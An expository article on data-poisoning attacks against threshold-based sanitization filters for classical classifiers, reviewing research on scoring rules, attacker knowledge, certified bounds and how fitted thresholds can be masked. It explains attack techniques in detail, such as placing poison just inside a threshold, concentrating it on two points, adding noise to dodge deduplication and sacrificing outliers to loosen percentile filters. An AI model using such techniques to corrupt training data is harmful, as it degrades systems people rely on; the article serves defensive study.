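# Data poisoning against threshold-based filters: how attackers and defenders adapt to each other

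## How a threshold filter works and what the attacker is assumed to know

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through the examples it learns from. A spam classifier learns to tell junk from legitimate mail from thousands of labelled messages, and its operator may retrain it as new mail arrives. Anyone who can send an email can then add a message to the next training set. A poisoned example is a message that someone has written or altered to change what the classifier learns. The attacker needs no access to the operator's machines. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) note in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that creating a user account can be enough. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces the first known case to a 2006 attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà and colleagues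 (2022) reviewed more than 100 papers from fifteen years of work.

In what NIST calls an availability attack, the attacker wants the model to fail broadly. An early example is spam stuffed with long runs of words from legitimate mail. A classifier trained on this spam starts blocking legitimate messages too, until it is useless. In a targeted attack, the model still works for nearly everybody and gives a wrong answer only on cases the attacker has picked, such as a fake-news classifier that passes every page from one website. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned examples train the model to link a trigger pattern, such as a small patch on an image, with a label the attacker has chosen. The model misbehaves only when the trigger appears, so the attacker must control some of the later inputs as well as some of the training data.

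Recent papers keep these distinctions but group the attacks differently. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) separates availability attacks from integrity attacks and classes backdoors as integrity attacks, while *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) separates indiscriminate attacks from targeted ones and classes backdoors as targeted. An availability attack lowers overall accuracy, so a defender who monitors accuracy can notice it, but a targeted attack or a backdoor affects so few inputs that average accuracy is a poor way to detect it.

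### The filtering procedure

A common defence is to look for poisoned examples before training and throw them out. Most papers call this data sanitization; "filter" is the shorter word. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, explain the reasoning from the attacker's side. A poisoned example that resembles the genuine data will do little to change the model, so an attacker who wants a large effect has to submit something different, and a defender who rejects whatever looks too different takes that option away. The procedure has four steps:

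1. Calculate reference statistics from the data, such as the average of each class.
2. Give every example a score for how far it departs from those statistics.
3. Reject every example whose score passes the threshold.
4. Train the model on what remains.

The accepted region is the set of all examples that would pass the filter, including ones nobody has submitted yet. Papers often call it the feasible set.

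Suppose the data has a single feature with a centre at 0, and the filter rejects any value more than 3 units away. It rejects a poisoned value of 100 but accepts one of 2.99, which it cannot distinguish from a genuine 2.99. The filter still limits the harm each accepted example can do, at least while the centre stays fixed. Added to 99 genuine values that average 0, the 100 would have moved the average to 1, while the 2.99 moves it to about 0.03. If the defender calculates the centre from incoming data, accepted poison can move the centre too.

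### Five ways to score an example

Five scores recur in the literature, and Koh and colleagues define all of them for two-class data. In their definitions, x is an example's features, y is its label (+1 or −1), and μ_y is the centre of class y, the average of the examples with that label.

The simplest score is the straight-line distance to the class centre, ‖x − μ_y‖. Its accepted region is a ball around each centre, hence the name "sphere defense" in Steinhardt and colleagues. This score treats all directions alike, although often only some of them help tell the classes apart. The slab score uses only the direction of the line joining the two class centres. It measures how far along that line an example lies from its own centre, multiplied by the distance between the centres: |(μ₊ − μ₋) · (x − μ_y)|. Suppose the centres are at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and an example of the first class is at (0,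 3). Its distance to its centre is 3, but its slab score is 0 because its offset from the centre is at right angles to the line. If the example were at (3, 0) instead, the distance would still be 3, but the slab score would be 3 × 4 = 12. Some defenders filter on both scores at once.

A filter based on training loss instead takes the relevant direction from a model. The defender trains once on all the data, including the poison, and scores each example by how badly the model fits it. For a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, the loss is max(0, 1 − y θ·x), where x is the example's features, y is its label (+1 or −1) and θ is the model's weights. An example well on the correct side of the boundary scores zero, and the score rises linearly as an example moves further onto the wrong side.

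The subspace score uses the fact that data with thousands of features often vary along relatively few directions. The defender finds the k main directions by singular value decomposition, collects them in a matrix β, and scores an example x by the length of the part those directions leave unexplained, ‖(I − ββᵀ)x‖. Koh and colleagues choose the smallest k that leaves at most 5% of the data's total squared size unexplained. Their last score is the distance from an example to its fifth nearest neighbour. It assumes nothing about the shape of the data, but an attacker can lower the scores of poisoned examples by placing several almost on top of one another, so that each has close neighbours.

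Each of the five scores measures how much an example differs from the rest of the data in some respect, but poisoned examples may not differ in that respect. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), a filter removed the 5% of training examples that lay farthest from the overall mean. It caught none of the poisoned examples from two of the strongest backdoor attacks in the study. That result applies to only one crude score. NIST reports better results on image classifiers when the defender looks for outliers in the network's internal representation of each image, though this works less well against stealthy attacks.

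### Where the threshold comes from

A threshold is fixed when the poisoned data can influence neither the threshold nor the reference point from which the filter measures. Steinhardt and colleagues give the example of a text classifier that accepts only documents made up of words from an approved list. They also analyse an "oracle" filter, which measures distance from the true class centres. Nobody can build this filter because the true centres are unknown, but it is a useful benchmark because if harmful poison gets past even the oracle, a defender who must estimate the centres has reason to worry.

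In practice, defenders usually have to estimate the cut-off or the reference point from data that may include poison. A threshold estimated this way is called fitted, even if its cut-off is constant. For example, Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, study a detector that accepts everything within a constant radius r of a centre and recalculates the centre as new data arrive. The accepted region moves with the centre, which the attacker's data can shift.

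Many filters use a percentile threshold, which is fitted to reject a set share of the data. Koh and colleagues, for example, drop the highest-scoring 5% of each class. The defender does not have to choose a distance in arbitrary units, but the filter always discards 5% of the data, even when there is no attack. If 30 of 1,000 examples are poisoned, the filter rejects 50. At least 20 of those are genuine examples rejected by mistake (false positives), and all 50 are if every poisoned example scores below the threshold.

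A percentile can also give a fixed threshold, provided the defender calculates it on data the attacker could not tamper with. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) do this in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*. They assume that an operator who cannot check all incoming data can check a small part of it. They use this clean reference set to build a separate outlier detector for each class, score the trusted examples, and set the threshold at a percentile of those scores, such as the 95th or 99th. The percentile is then roughly the share of genuine data that will pass the filter, and new data do not affect the threshold. The method depends on the reference set being clean, and Paudice and colleagues warn that poisoned data in it would also poison the detector.

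### What the attacker may know

To get past a filter, an attacker would like to know which score it uses, its exact threshold, what the genuine data look like, and whether a given submission got through. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017) gives a similar list for classifiers in general: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the fitted parameters, and any feedback the system gives. Researchers describe the attacker's knowledge as perfect, limited or zero, or call the attacks white-box, gray-box or black-box. The term "zero knowledge" is somewhat misleading, because even these attackers know what the system is for. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) gives the example of someone attacking a system that recognises animals, who already knows that it was trained on pictures of animals.

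The attacker's knowledge is separate from its capacity, which is how much poison it can insert. Koh and colleagues allow up to 3 poisoned examples for every 100 genuine ones, a poison ratio (ε) of 3%. Kloft and Laskov instead count poisoned examples as a fraction of all incoming data, the poison share (ν), which equals ε/(1+ε). The two figures are nearly equal at 3%, but a poison ratio of 30% is a poison share of about 23%. In both papers the attacker can add examples but cannot alter existing ones.

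In most of the theoretical work, the attacker is assumed to know a great deal. Steinhardt and colleagues assume full knowledge of the defender's algorithm and the clean training data, and Koh and colleagues add the test set. The usual justification is Kerckhoffs's principle, which the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed in 1883: a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Kloft and Laskov apply this to learning systems, arguing that a defence must not depend on keeping its workings secret. The analogy is imperfect because a cipher still has a secret key. Keeping the exact threshold secret would give less protection than a good key, which looks random, because the threshold depends on the data and an attacker can often find similar data.

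Researchers also assume perfect knowledge because it lets them estimate the worst case. Paudice and colleagues give this reason while conceding that the assumption is unrealistic. Biggio and Roli likewise speak of empirical upper bounds on the damage, but that term is a little too strong for any single experiment. Finding the best possible poison is in general computationally intractable, so researchers use searches that may miss the strongest attack. Such an experiment shows that at least the measured damage is possible, and an attacker with a better search may do more. Only a proof that covers every attack can establish a true upper bound.

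A less informed attacker may do nearly as well as a better informed one. Kloft and Laskov point out that in network security, an attacker can listen to the traffic of the application that the detector protects and collect roughly the same genuine data the detector learned from. Biggio and Roli describe the general method of gathering a surrogate data set from a similar source and training a stand-in for the target. The same method works on a threshold. An attacker who suspects that a filter drops the top 5% can score a thousand similar examples, find the 95th percentile, and aim a little below it.

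The margin matters because overestimating the filter's threshold makes the attack fail completely, while underestimating it only weakens the attack. In *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018) had an attacker add one poisoned example to 50 genuine ones, keeping it within a chosen distance of its nearest neighbour, while the defender rejected anything beyond a distance of 1, 3 or 5. The poisoned example got through and had its effect when the attacker's limit was below the defender's, but the filter removed it when the attacker's limit was above.

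In that test, the attacker and defender used the same score. Frederickson and colleagues also designed poisoned examples against the nearest-neighbour distance, then ran three other outlier detectors on them, using spam, credit and voting data. In most cases the poisoned examples no longer received the highest scores, although those from the same attack without the distance limit had stood out clearly. This suggests that an attacker does not need to know the exact rule. But this evidence is weaker than it looks because each test had only two poisoned examples among 40 genuine ones, and a strict threshold can still remove an example that does not have the highest score.

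Feedback would make the threshold easier to guess. If the attacker can see whether each submission got through, and the threshold stays fixed, trying the midpoint of the remaining range each time narrows 100 units of uncertainty to about 0.1 in ten attempts. But a training pipeline can drop an example silently, and the contributor would then have to infer the outcome from how later models behave.

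### Reacting and anticipating

Once attacker and defender can learn about each other, they enter an arms race in which each adapts to the other's last move. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) uses spam as an example. When a classifier learns that "cheap" is a sign of spam, spammers write "che4p". The operator retrains the classifier on the new messages so that it recognises "che4p", and the spammers look for another spelling. Around 2006 spammers moved their text into images. Defenders responded with software that reads text in images, spammers added visual noise to defeat it, and defenders turned to classifiers that analyse how the image looks. Image spam later declined, possibly because of these defences and possibly because images took more resources to make and send.

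Biggio and colleagues call this a reactive race, because the defender studies attacks that have already happened and remains exposed to the next one. They recommend a proactive race, in which the designer anticipates attacks, simulates them, fixes the weaknesses they reveal, and repeats the process before the system goes live. With the rule from earlier, a reactive defender who finds poison at 2.99 lowers the threshold to 2, the attacker moves to 1.99, and the filter removes more genuine data each round. Frederickson and colleagues note that a low threshold will also reject genuine data that drift over time. A proactive defender assumes from the start that the attacker will sit just inside any threshold, and compares thresholds by how much harm the attacker can still do and how much genuine data the filter removes.

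Anticipation covers only the attackers the designer has thought to model, and Biggio and colleagues claim only that it slows attackers down, because each new attack takes more time, skill and money. It does at least help defenders avoid trusting a filter just because it stops earlier attacks. None of the earlier poisoning methods that Koh and colleagues tried could get past their five filters, but the same filters failed against filter-aware attacks, which search for damaging examples only inside the accepted region.

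## Proofs about one training run with a fixed, known threshold

The easiest case to analyse is a single training run in which the attacker knows the threshold and cannot move it. This attacker has no reason to submit anything the filter will reject, so the analysis only needs to consider how much harm accepted examples can do.

### One feature

Take n genuine values with an average of 0, and a filter that rejects anything more than r away from 0. An attacker who adds εn poisoned values does best by putting them all at r, or a hair inside it. They add εnr to the total, which now covers n(1 + ε) values, so the average moves by

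εr / (1 + ε).

With ε = 0.03 and r = 3, the shift is 0.09/1.03, or about 0.087. No other choice of accepted values can produce a larger shift, because the threshold limits each poisoned example to adding at most r to the total. An attacker who knows the threshold can make every poisoned example add exactly r.

If the genuine values have a standard deviation of 1, a shift of 0.087 is small compared with their spread, but it does not shrink as the dataset grows. Chance moves the average of 10,000 genuine values by about 0.01 and the average of a million by about 0.001. Poison at the same ratio moves the average by 0.087 in both cases.

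The cap raises the number of examples an attacker needs. Without a filter, a single value of about 500 moves the average of 1,000 genuine values by 0.5. With a threshold of 3, the same shift takes 200 poisoned values. How much this helps the defender depends on how hard it is for the attacker to add examples, and it may be easy. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of models trained on sensor readings, where the devices often come from a few suppliers and share vulnerabilities, so an attacker who can compromise one can compromise many with little extra effort.

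In one dimension, no other method could do much better than a threshold. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain why every way of estimating an average from poisoned data has an error of order ε. Suppose the genuine data could come from either of two normal distributions whose means differ slightly. If the distributions overlap enough, the attacker can add poison to each so that the two mixtures are identical, and no calculation can then reveal which mean is the true one. For a standard deviation of 1 and ε = 0.03, the means can be about 0.075 apart, so any method must be off by about 0.04 in at least one of the two cases. The threshold's error of 0.087 is a little over twice that.

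### Ten thousand features

Each example now has 10,000 independent, normally distributed features with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared distance of a genuine example from the centre is the sum of 10,000 squares that average 1, so the distance is about 100. About 95% of genuine examples lie at distances between 98.6 and 101.4. A filter that scores examples by distance therefore needs a threshold a little above 100 to let most genuine examples through.

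A genuine example spreads its distance of 100 over all the features, but a poisoned example can sit at 100 on one feature and at 0 on all the others. The filter accepts it because its overall distance is ordinary, although a check of that one feature would reveal a value 100 standard deviations out. At a poison ratio of 3%, the centre shifts by 0.03 × 100/1.03, or about 2.9 standard deviations. Diakonikolas and Kane write that, with d features, the attacker can shift the mean by an amount of order ε√d, while the error that no method can avoid stays at order ε.

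Lowering the threshold increases the shift that the attacker can cause. Suppose the defender has 10,000 genuine examples and 300 poisoned ones, and cuts the threshold to 99. The attacker moves the poisoned examples to just under 99, where they have almost the same effect. But the filter now rejects about 92% of the genuine examples, leaving roughly 800 alongside the 300 poisoned ones, and the shift grows from 2.9 to about 27.

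The attack works because the poisoned examples all shift the centre in the same direction, and the filter scores examples by overall distance, which carries no information about direction. If the attacker placed the same 300 examples 100 from the centre in random directions, their effects would largely cancel and the centre would move by only about 0.17. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that the defender needs only to detect a group that shifts the centre together, not to identify every poisoned example, which may be impossible. Such a group increases the variance along its own direction, in this example from 1 to more than 280. The algorithms they describe find the direction in which the data vary most, remove or down-weight examples that are extreme along it, and repeat until no direction has unusually high variance. Under suitable assumptions about the genuine data, the remaining error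 does not grow with the number of features.

### A bound that covers every attack

The operator of a classifier cares about its mistakes, and a large shift in the data may not cause many. Steinhardt and colleagues devised a way to calculate an approximate upper limit, which they call a certificate, on the damage that any attack inside the accepted region can do.

The attacker wants to choose εn poisoned examples so that the trained model has the highest possible average loss on new data. Nobody can solve that problem exactly in general, so Steinhardt and colleagues replace it with an easier one. They use the average loss on the genuine training data as a stand-in for the loss on new data. They then add the loss on the poisoned examples, which can only raise the total because no loss is negative. Finally, they assume that the defender trains on all the genuine data, including any the filter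 would reject. What remains is a contest over the total training loss, where θ again stands for the model's weights:

For each poison set in the accepted region, there is a minimum total loss that any θ can achieve on the genuine and poisoned data together. M is the largest of these minimum losses, divided by n.

The order matters here. The attacker commits to a set of poisoned examples, and training then finds the model that fits the combined data best. Steinhardt and colleagues reverse the order, so that the defender commits to a model and the attacker responds to it. Moving second can only help the attacker, so the value of the reversed game is at least M. The reversed game is also much simpler. Against a model that cannot change, the best attack is to find the one accepted example with the highest loss and submit it εn times. The damage is then

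U(θ) = (average loss of θ on the genuine data) + ε × (highest loss of θ on any accepted example).

Every θ gives a valid upper bound on M. Suppose some model θ has an average loss of 0.04 on the genuine data and a loss of at most 0.2 on anything the filter would accept. With ε = 0.3, U(θ) is 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.10. Training on the poisoned data minimises the total loss, so the trained model's total is no higher than this model's, which is at most 0.10 whatever the attacker submits. The bound holds as long as this model exists, even if the defender never uses it.

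To get the tightest bound, one looks for the θ with the lowest U(θ). The algorithm starts from a model with all weights at zero and repeats three steps εn times:

1. Find the accepted example that the current model fits worst, and add it to a list.
2. Calculate U(θ) for the current model, and keep the lowest value so far, U*.
3. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the genuine data plus ε times its loss on the example just found, while keeping the weights within a set size.

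For a support vector machine filtered by the sphere and slab scores, the first step solves one quadratic program (a standard optimisation problem) per label. At the end, U* is the bound, and the list is an attack that an attacker could carry out.

Proposition 1 in the paper bounds the gap between the two. Let A be the total loss, divided by n, after the defender trains on the listed examples together with the genuine data. Then A ≤ M ≤ U*, and the gap between U* and A is at most the algorithm's average regret. In online learning, where a learner updates a model one step at a time, regret is the total loss of the successive models minus the total loss of the best single model chosen with hindsight. In the proof, the algorithm faces the worst accepted example for its current model at each step, so its loss at that step is exactly U(θ), and its average loss is at least U*. The best single model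 in hindsight is the one that training on the whole list would produce, and its average loss is A. The difference between the two averages is the average regret.

With a well-chosen step size, average regret after T steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of poisoned examples. At a poison ratio of 30%, a data set of 13,000 examples gives about 3,900 steps, and the attack closely matches the bound. At 3%, a data set of 1,800 examples gives 54 steps, so the guarantee is looser.

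### When the certificate holds

Proposition 1 is exact, but it concerns M, which stands in for the loss the operator cares about. Replacing loss on new data with loss on the training data requires enough genuine data and a limit on the size of the model's weights. The error from this step falls roughly as 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as much data. Dogfish, a set of dog and fish photographs that Steinhardt and colleagues use, may have too little data, with 1,800 training images and 2,048 features per image. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested an attack on Dogfish with no filter and an attacker who could see the test images. The poisoned model did far worse on those images than on the clean training data.

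The assumption that the defender trains on all the genuine data is safe when the filter rejects little of it. In Steinhardt and colleagues' plots, however, each of the two thresholds is set at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so a real filter with these settings would remove at least 30% of the genuine examples. If those include examples that define the boundary between the classes, the trained model may be worse than the certificate implies.

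The loss must also be convex, so that training cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. This excludes neural networks, where an attacker might steer training towards a bad solution even though a good one exists. Because the calculation needs clean data, Steinhardt and colleagues offer it as a way to compare filters at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a system already in use. The certificate limits only the average loss, so it does not cover targeted attacks.

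Later certificates drop the convexity requirement. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) gives bounds that hold whether the attacker makes small changes to existing examples or inserts arbitrary ones. It tracks the range of weights that poisoned data could produce at each training step. Because it overestimates this range at each step, the final bound can be too loose to be useful. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* by writing the poisoning, the entire training run and the test as one optimisation problem, whose solution gives both the strongest attack and an exact bound. This requires a lot of computation, and they obtain exact certificates only for small linear models. The guarantee also holds only for one random starting point and one order of the data. Replacement examples must come from a bounded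 region, which could be a sphere or slab around a fixed centre, so the method could in principle certify a fixed filter.

### Why images resisted and film reviews did not

Steinhardt and colleagues ran their algorithm against the oracle filter, which knows the true class centres, with the sphere and slab scores combined. They tested it on Dogfish and on MNIST-1-7, which has 13,007 training images of handwritten ones and sevens. On both data sets, none of the attacks they tried pushed the error of a support vector machine above 4%, even at a poison ratio of 30%. The certified limits were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. (A misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so a limit on average loss is also a limit on the error rate.) Subject to the assumptions above, the true worst case for each data set lies between the highest error the attacks reached and the certified limit. The result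 depends heavily on the attacker being unable to move the centres. When the centres were calculated from the poisoned data, the same amount of poison did far more damage.

Text was much easier to poison. On IMDB, a collection of 25,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative, a poison ratio of 3%, or 750 reviews, raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though every poisoned review had to pass a filter better than anyone could build. The upper bound was well above what the attack achieved, partly because its calculation allowed fractional word counts, which real reviews cannot have. For IMDB, the attack is therefore the informative half of the result, since it proves that poisoning can do at least this much damage.

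The formula for U(θ) helps explain the difference. The bound is low only if a single model fits the genuine data well and fits no point in the accepted region very badly. In MNIST-1-7 the two classes are far apart compared with their spread, so the filter rejects a poisoned example labelled "seven" before it gets far into the region occupied by the ones. IMDB has 89,527 features, one for each distinct word, and most reveal little about whether a review is favourable. Steinhardt and colleagues suggest that these irrelevant features enlarge the accepted region without moving the classes apart. As in the calculation with 10,000 features, most of a genuine review's distance from the centre of its class comes from words that hardly matter, while an attacker can move a poisoned example just as far using only words that do.

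Suya and colleagues tested this explanation. They trained a classifier on clean data and measured the gap between the class averages along the direction of its weights, the only direction that affects its decisions. They then divided this gap separately by the spread within the classes and by the width of the region open to the attacker. A low value of either ratio should mean greater vulnerability. The table gives both ratios for support vector machines, with the rise in error from the best attack at a poison ratio of 3%. The attacks on the first three data sets faced no filter. The IMDB figure comes from earlier attacks that had to pass filters, so it probably understates the danger. Enron is a set of emails labelled as spam or legitimate.

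| Data set | Gap ÷ spread | Gap ÷ width open to attacker | Rise in error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 5.58 | 0.23 | 2.4 |
| Dogfish | 4.94 | 0.05 | 7.9 |
| Enron | 1.15 | 0.01 | 31.9 |
| IMDB | 1.95 | 0.001 | 19.1 |

A pattern across a few data sets is weak evidence of cause, but Suya and colleagues also changed the width alone, which is the factor a filter controls. They left the genuine MNIST-1-7 images unchanged and let poisoned ones have pixel values up to 10, which is unrealistic because real pixels stop at 1. The rise in error grew from 2.4 to 15.6 points.

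A filter can narrow the accepted region, but it does not move the classes further apart. When Suya and colleagues added the sphere and slab filter to Enron, the gap between the classes rose from about 0.01 to 0.11 of the width available to the attacker, but the ratio of the gap to the spread of the classes stayed the same. The increase in error from poisoning fell only from 31.9 to 25.6 percentage points. On Dogfish, where the classes are further apart, the same kind of filter halved the increase, from 8.7 to 4.3 points.

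A filter also makes it possible to prove much lower limits on the error. Without one, Suya and colleagues could guarantee only that the error would stay below about 20% on MNIST-1-7 and 35% on Dogfish with 3% poison. Steinhardt and colleagues' limits with a filter are 7% and 10%, even with ten times as much poison. Part of that difference may come from slack in the unfiltered bounds, since the best attacks reached only 3.6% and 8.7% error.

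### Two distinct points are enough

In the MNIST-1-7 experiment, the algorithm could place poison anywhere in the accepted region, but it put most of it around a single point on the edge. Koh and colleagues later proved that an attacker can concentrate poison like this without weakening the attack. Their theorem covers two-class support vector machines and logistic regression, a similar linear classifier that outputs probabilities. It requires a fixed accepted region that is convex for each class, which means that the straight line between any two accepted examples of a class stays inside the region. Under these conditions, an attacker can replace any set of poisoned examples with one that is no larger, contains only two distinct examples (one for each class), and makes the defender learn exactly the same weights.

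The proof uses the fact that the gradients of all the examples' losses and the gradient of the regularisation term, which keeps the weights small, add up to zero at the minimum of the training loss. The poisoned examples affect this total only through the sum of their gradients. If other poisoned examples have the same sum at those weights, the total is still zero, and because the regularised loss has a single minimum, training must arrive at the same weights.

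For a support vector machine, an example on the wrong side of the boundary, or too close to it, pulls with −yx, its features multiplied by minus its label. Two poisoned examples of the positive class at (2, 0) and (0, 2) together pull with (−2, −2), and so do two copies of their midpoint, (1, 1). The filter accepts the midpoint too, because the region it accepts is convex. The attacker can repeat this until all the poison in a class is at one point. Examples well on the correct side of the boundary exert no pull, so the attacker can drop them. In logistic regression, the pull also depends on how badly the model fits the example, so the replacement is a weighted average. Koh and colleagues show that the attacker never needs more copies of it than the number of examples it replaces. The theorem allows fractional copies, such as 212.4 of one example, so a real attack has to round.

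Similar results hold for other models. Suya and colleagues worked out the optimal attack on a simplified linear classifier with one feature and two normally distributed classes of equal variance. The attack uses at most two distinct examples, one at each end of the permitted range, both with the wrong label. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) studies how to spoil a straight line fitted to the ranks of a sorted list of numbers. In a relaxed version of this problem, the best attack uses the whole budget and, under a condition on the data, puts every poisoned point on a single value.

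Concentrating the poison helps an attacker hide it because many scores measure how isolated an example is. Close neighbours lower each poisoned example's nearest-neighbour score, and a large enough cluster can create one of the main directions that the subspace score counts as normal. Concentration can also lower the loss score. When a model is trained on all the data, fitting 100 examples in one place reduces the total loss more than fitting a lone outlier, and once the model fits them, their losses are low. The distance and slab scores are harder to manipulate this way because a small share of poison barely moves the class centres. But their accepted regions are convex, so an attacker who has found any successful attack inside them can still concentrate it on two points.

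The theorem assumes a fixed region, but the subspace, loss and nearest-neighbour filters recalculate theirs from data that include the poison. Koh and colleagues expect this to favour the attacker, since a filter fitted to a tight cluster tends to treat the cluster as normal, but they do not prove it.

Concentration also reduces the computation the attack needs. For IMDB, optimising two reviews instead of 750 separate ones cuts the number of word counts to choose from about 67 million to about 179,000.

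A defender could delete duplicates, but Koh and colleagues point out that the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy, so that no two are identical but all stay close together.

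## Calculations for thresholds fitted to data that may be poisoned

When the threshold is fixed, the attacker's only option is to submit the most damaging examples the filter accepts. When the defender calculates the threshold or the centre from incoming data, the attacker can also change those statistics so that the filter accepts examples it would otherwise reject.

### Three standard deviations from the mean

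A familiar rule rejects any value more than 3 standard deviations from the mean. On clean, normally distributed data, it rejects about 0.27% of values. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) repeats a 2013 warning by Leys and colleagues that the rule remains common even though outliers distort both the mean and the standard deviation.

Suppose the genuine values have mean 0 and variance 1, and a share ν of all the data is poison at a single value v. The mean of the whole data set is then νv, and its variance is (1−ν)(1+νv²). The poison's distance from the mean, in standard deviations, is

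v√(1−ν) / √(1+νv²).

As v grows, the mean rises and the standard deviation grows almost in proportion to v, so the expression approaches √((1−ν)/ν) from below. With ν = 5%, this limit is 4.36, and the rule rejects poison only above 4.24, whereas a fixed threshold would reject anything above 3. With ν = 10%, the limit is exactly 3, so the rule never rejects the poison, however large v is.

If a filter rejects values more than k standard deviations from the mean, poison can pass at any value once it makes up 1/(1+k²) of the data. That share is 20% for a limit of 2 standard deviations, 10% for 3, and just under 4% for 5. A defender who loosens the limit to keep more genuine data therefore reduces the amount of poison needed to disable the filter.

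These figures assume that the attacker wants every poisoned example to pass. An attacker willing to lose some can do far more damage. In a dataset of 950 genuine values, 40 poisoned values at 300 and 10 at 1,000, the ten extreme values raise the standard deviation to about 115, which puts the upper limit at about 366. The rule rejects those ten but accepts the other 40, and the average of the surviving data is about 12. The defender can respond by reapplying the rule to the surviving data until it rejects nothing more. Here, the second pass removes the 40 values at 300. Repetition does not help once poison at a single value makes up 10% of the remaining data.

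Statisticians use the term masking for cases where outliers distort the reference statistics so much that the outliers no longer look unusual. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, illustrate it with five measurements of a length, all close to 6.3, where somebody records 6.31 as 63.1. The mean jumps from 6.29 to 17.65 and the standard deviation from 0.035 to 25.41, so the wrong value is only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean. A larger error would not have stood out more, because no value in a set of n can lie more than (n−1)/√n standard deviations from the mean (1.79 for five values). With ten values or fewer, the three-standard-deviation rule cannot reject any value.

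Swamping is the opposite error, in which outliers make genuine data look unusual. It happens easily when the centre is fitted but the radius is constant. If 5% of the data sits at 100, the centre moves from 0 to 5, and a filter with a radius of 3 accepts only values between 2 and 8. It rejects the poison and about 98% of the genuine data. *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (2016) reports simulations of a detector that tests each example by leaving it out and measuring the effect. The detector should have flagged 5% of the harmless examples, but in the most extreme settings it flagged nearly all of them.

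### The median and its breakdown point

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of the data that someone must replace to push the estimate arbitrarily far. A single value can do this to the mean or the standard deviation, so for large data sets their breakdown point is effectively 0%. The median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from their own median, both have a breakdown point of about 50%. This is the highest possible, since beyond it the poісoned values are the majority. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation on normal data. In the example of the five lengths, the median is 6.28 and the scaled MAD is 0.044 with or without the error, and the wrong value lies more than 1,200 scaled MADs from the median.

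The attacker can still move these statistics a little. If 5% of the data is poison far out on one side, the overall median is the genuine data's 52.6th percentile, which is 0.07 for standard normal data. The scaled MAD rises from 1 to about 1.06. The upper limit, set at the median plus three scaled MADs, is then about 3.26. With 10% poison, it is 3.57. The table gives the highest value that each rule accepts when all the poison has the same value, followed in brackets by the shift in the average.

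| Poison share | Fixed limit of 3 | Mean ± 3 standard deviations | Median ± 3 scaled MADs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.00 (0.03) | 3.16 (0.03) | 3.05 (0.03) |
| 5% | 3.00 (0.15) | 4.24 (0.21) | 3.26 (0.16) |
| 10% | 3.00 (0.30) | no limit | 3.57 (0.36) |
| 20% | 3.00 (0.60) | no limit | 4.47 (0.89) |

With 1% poison at one value, the choice of statistics hardly matters. At that level, the median and the MAD help mainly against sacrificial outliers, because they count an extreme value only as lying on one side, however extreme it is. *The identification of multiple outliers* (1993) reaches a similar but more general conclusion. Rules built on robust statistics and rules that start from the central data and test outwards both reach the highest possible breakdown points, but the robust ones do better in the worst case.

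The median is more robust than the mean but less precise on clean, normally distributed data, where it needs a sample about 57% larger to be equally precise. The usual boxplot rule assumes symmetry, and Rousseeuw and Hubert note that it flags many regular values when the data are skewed. A limit set at three MADs either side of the median is also symmetric, so it would have the same problem with skewed data such as incomes or file sizes.

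### Percentile thresholds

With a percentile threshold, unlike one based on the standard deviation, an extreme value counts for no more than any other rejected value. An attacker can still influence which examples fill the rule's rejection quota.

When all the poison stays inside the threshold, the filter rejects only genuine examples, and if the centre is also fitted, it rejects more of them from the side opposite the poison. Suppose a defender has 1,000 genuine values, normally distributed around 0, and an attacker adds 100 poisoned ones. The filter measures each value's distance from the average of all 1,100 and rejects the furthest 5%, or 55 values. The attacker can place the poison at about 2.15, which moves the centre to about 0.20. Low genuine values are now further from the centre than equally extreme high ones, so the filter rejects about 39 from the low end and only 16 from the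 high end. The average of the accepted data ends up at about 0.25. The attacker could have moved it to only 0.18 if the centre had stayed at 0.

Here the filter helps the attacker by discarding genuine data that would have counteracted the poison. Koh and colleagues point out that an attacker might deliberately make a filter discard particularly useful genuine examples. They leave this out of their attacks, which favours the defender.

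The attacker can instead fill the filter's rejection quota with outliers meant to be rejected. If someone adds 50 extreme examples to 1,000 genuine ones, a 5% rule rejects 52 of the 1,050. The outliers account for 50 of those, so the filter rejects only two genuine examples instead of 50. For a single normal feature with a known centre, the threshold loosens from about 1.96 to about 3 standard deviations. The filter also appears to work well, because nearly everything it rejects is obviously bad.

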